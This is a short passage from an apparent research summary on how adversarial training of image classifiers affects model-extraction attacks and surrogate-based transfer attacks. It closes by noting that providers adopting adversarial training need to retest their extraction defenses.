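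Khaled and colleagues also used a mild form of adversarial training. They crafted adversarial examples in advance, added them to the training set and retrained the model, whereas the standard method keeps crafting new examples as the model changes. Their protected house-number classifiers were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, but the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues showed large losses in accuracy. Stronger adversarial training might affect extraction differently.

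The copies inherited some of their targets' resistance to adversarial examples, which could make them better surrogates for attacking a defended target. Khaled and colleagues didn't test whether attacks crafted on their copies transferred back to the targets. An attacker can download a defended model for common image tasks, but extraction may be the only way to get one for a private task.

The extra risk is probably smaller than the protection, because even defended surrogates did little damage to defended targets in tests by Fenaux and colleagues. A provider that adopts adversarial training should still retest its extraction defenses, because a query limit that kept copies of the old model poor may not work for the new one.
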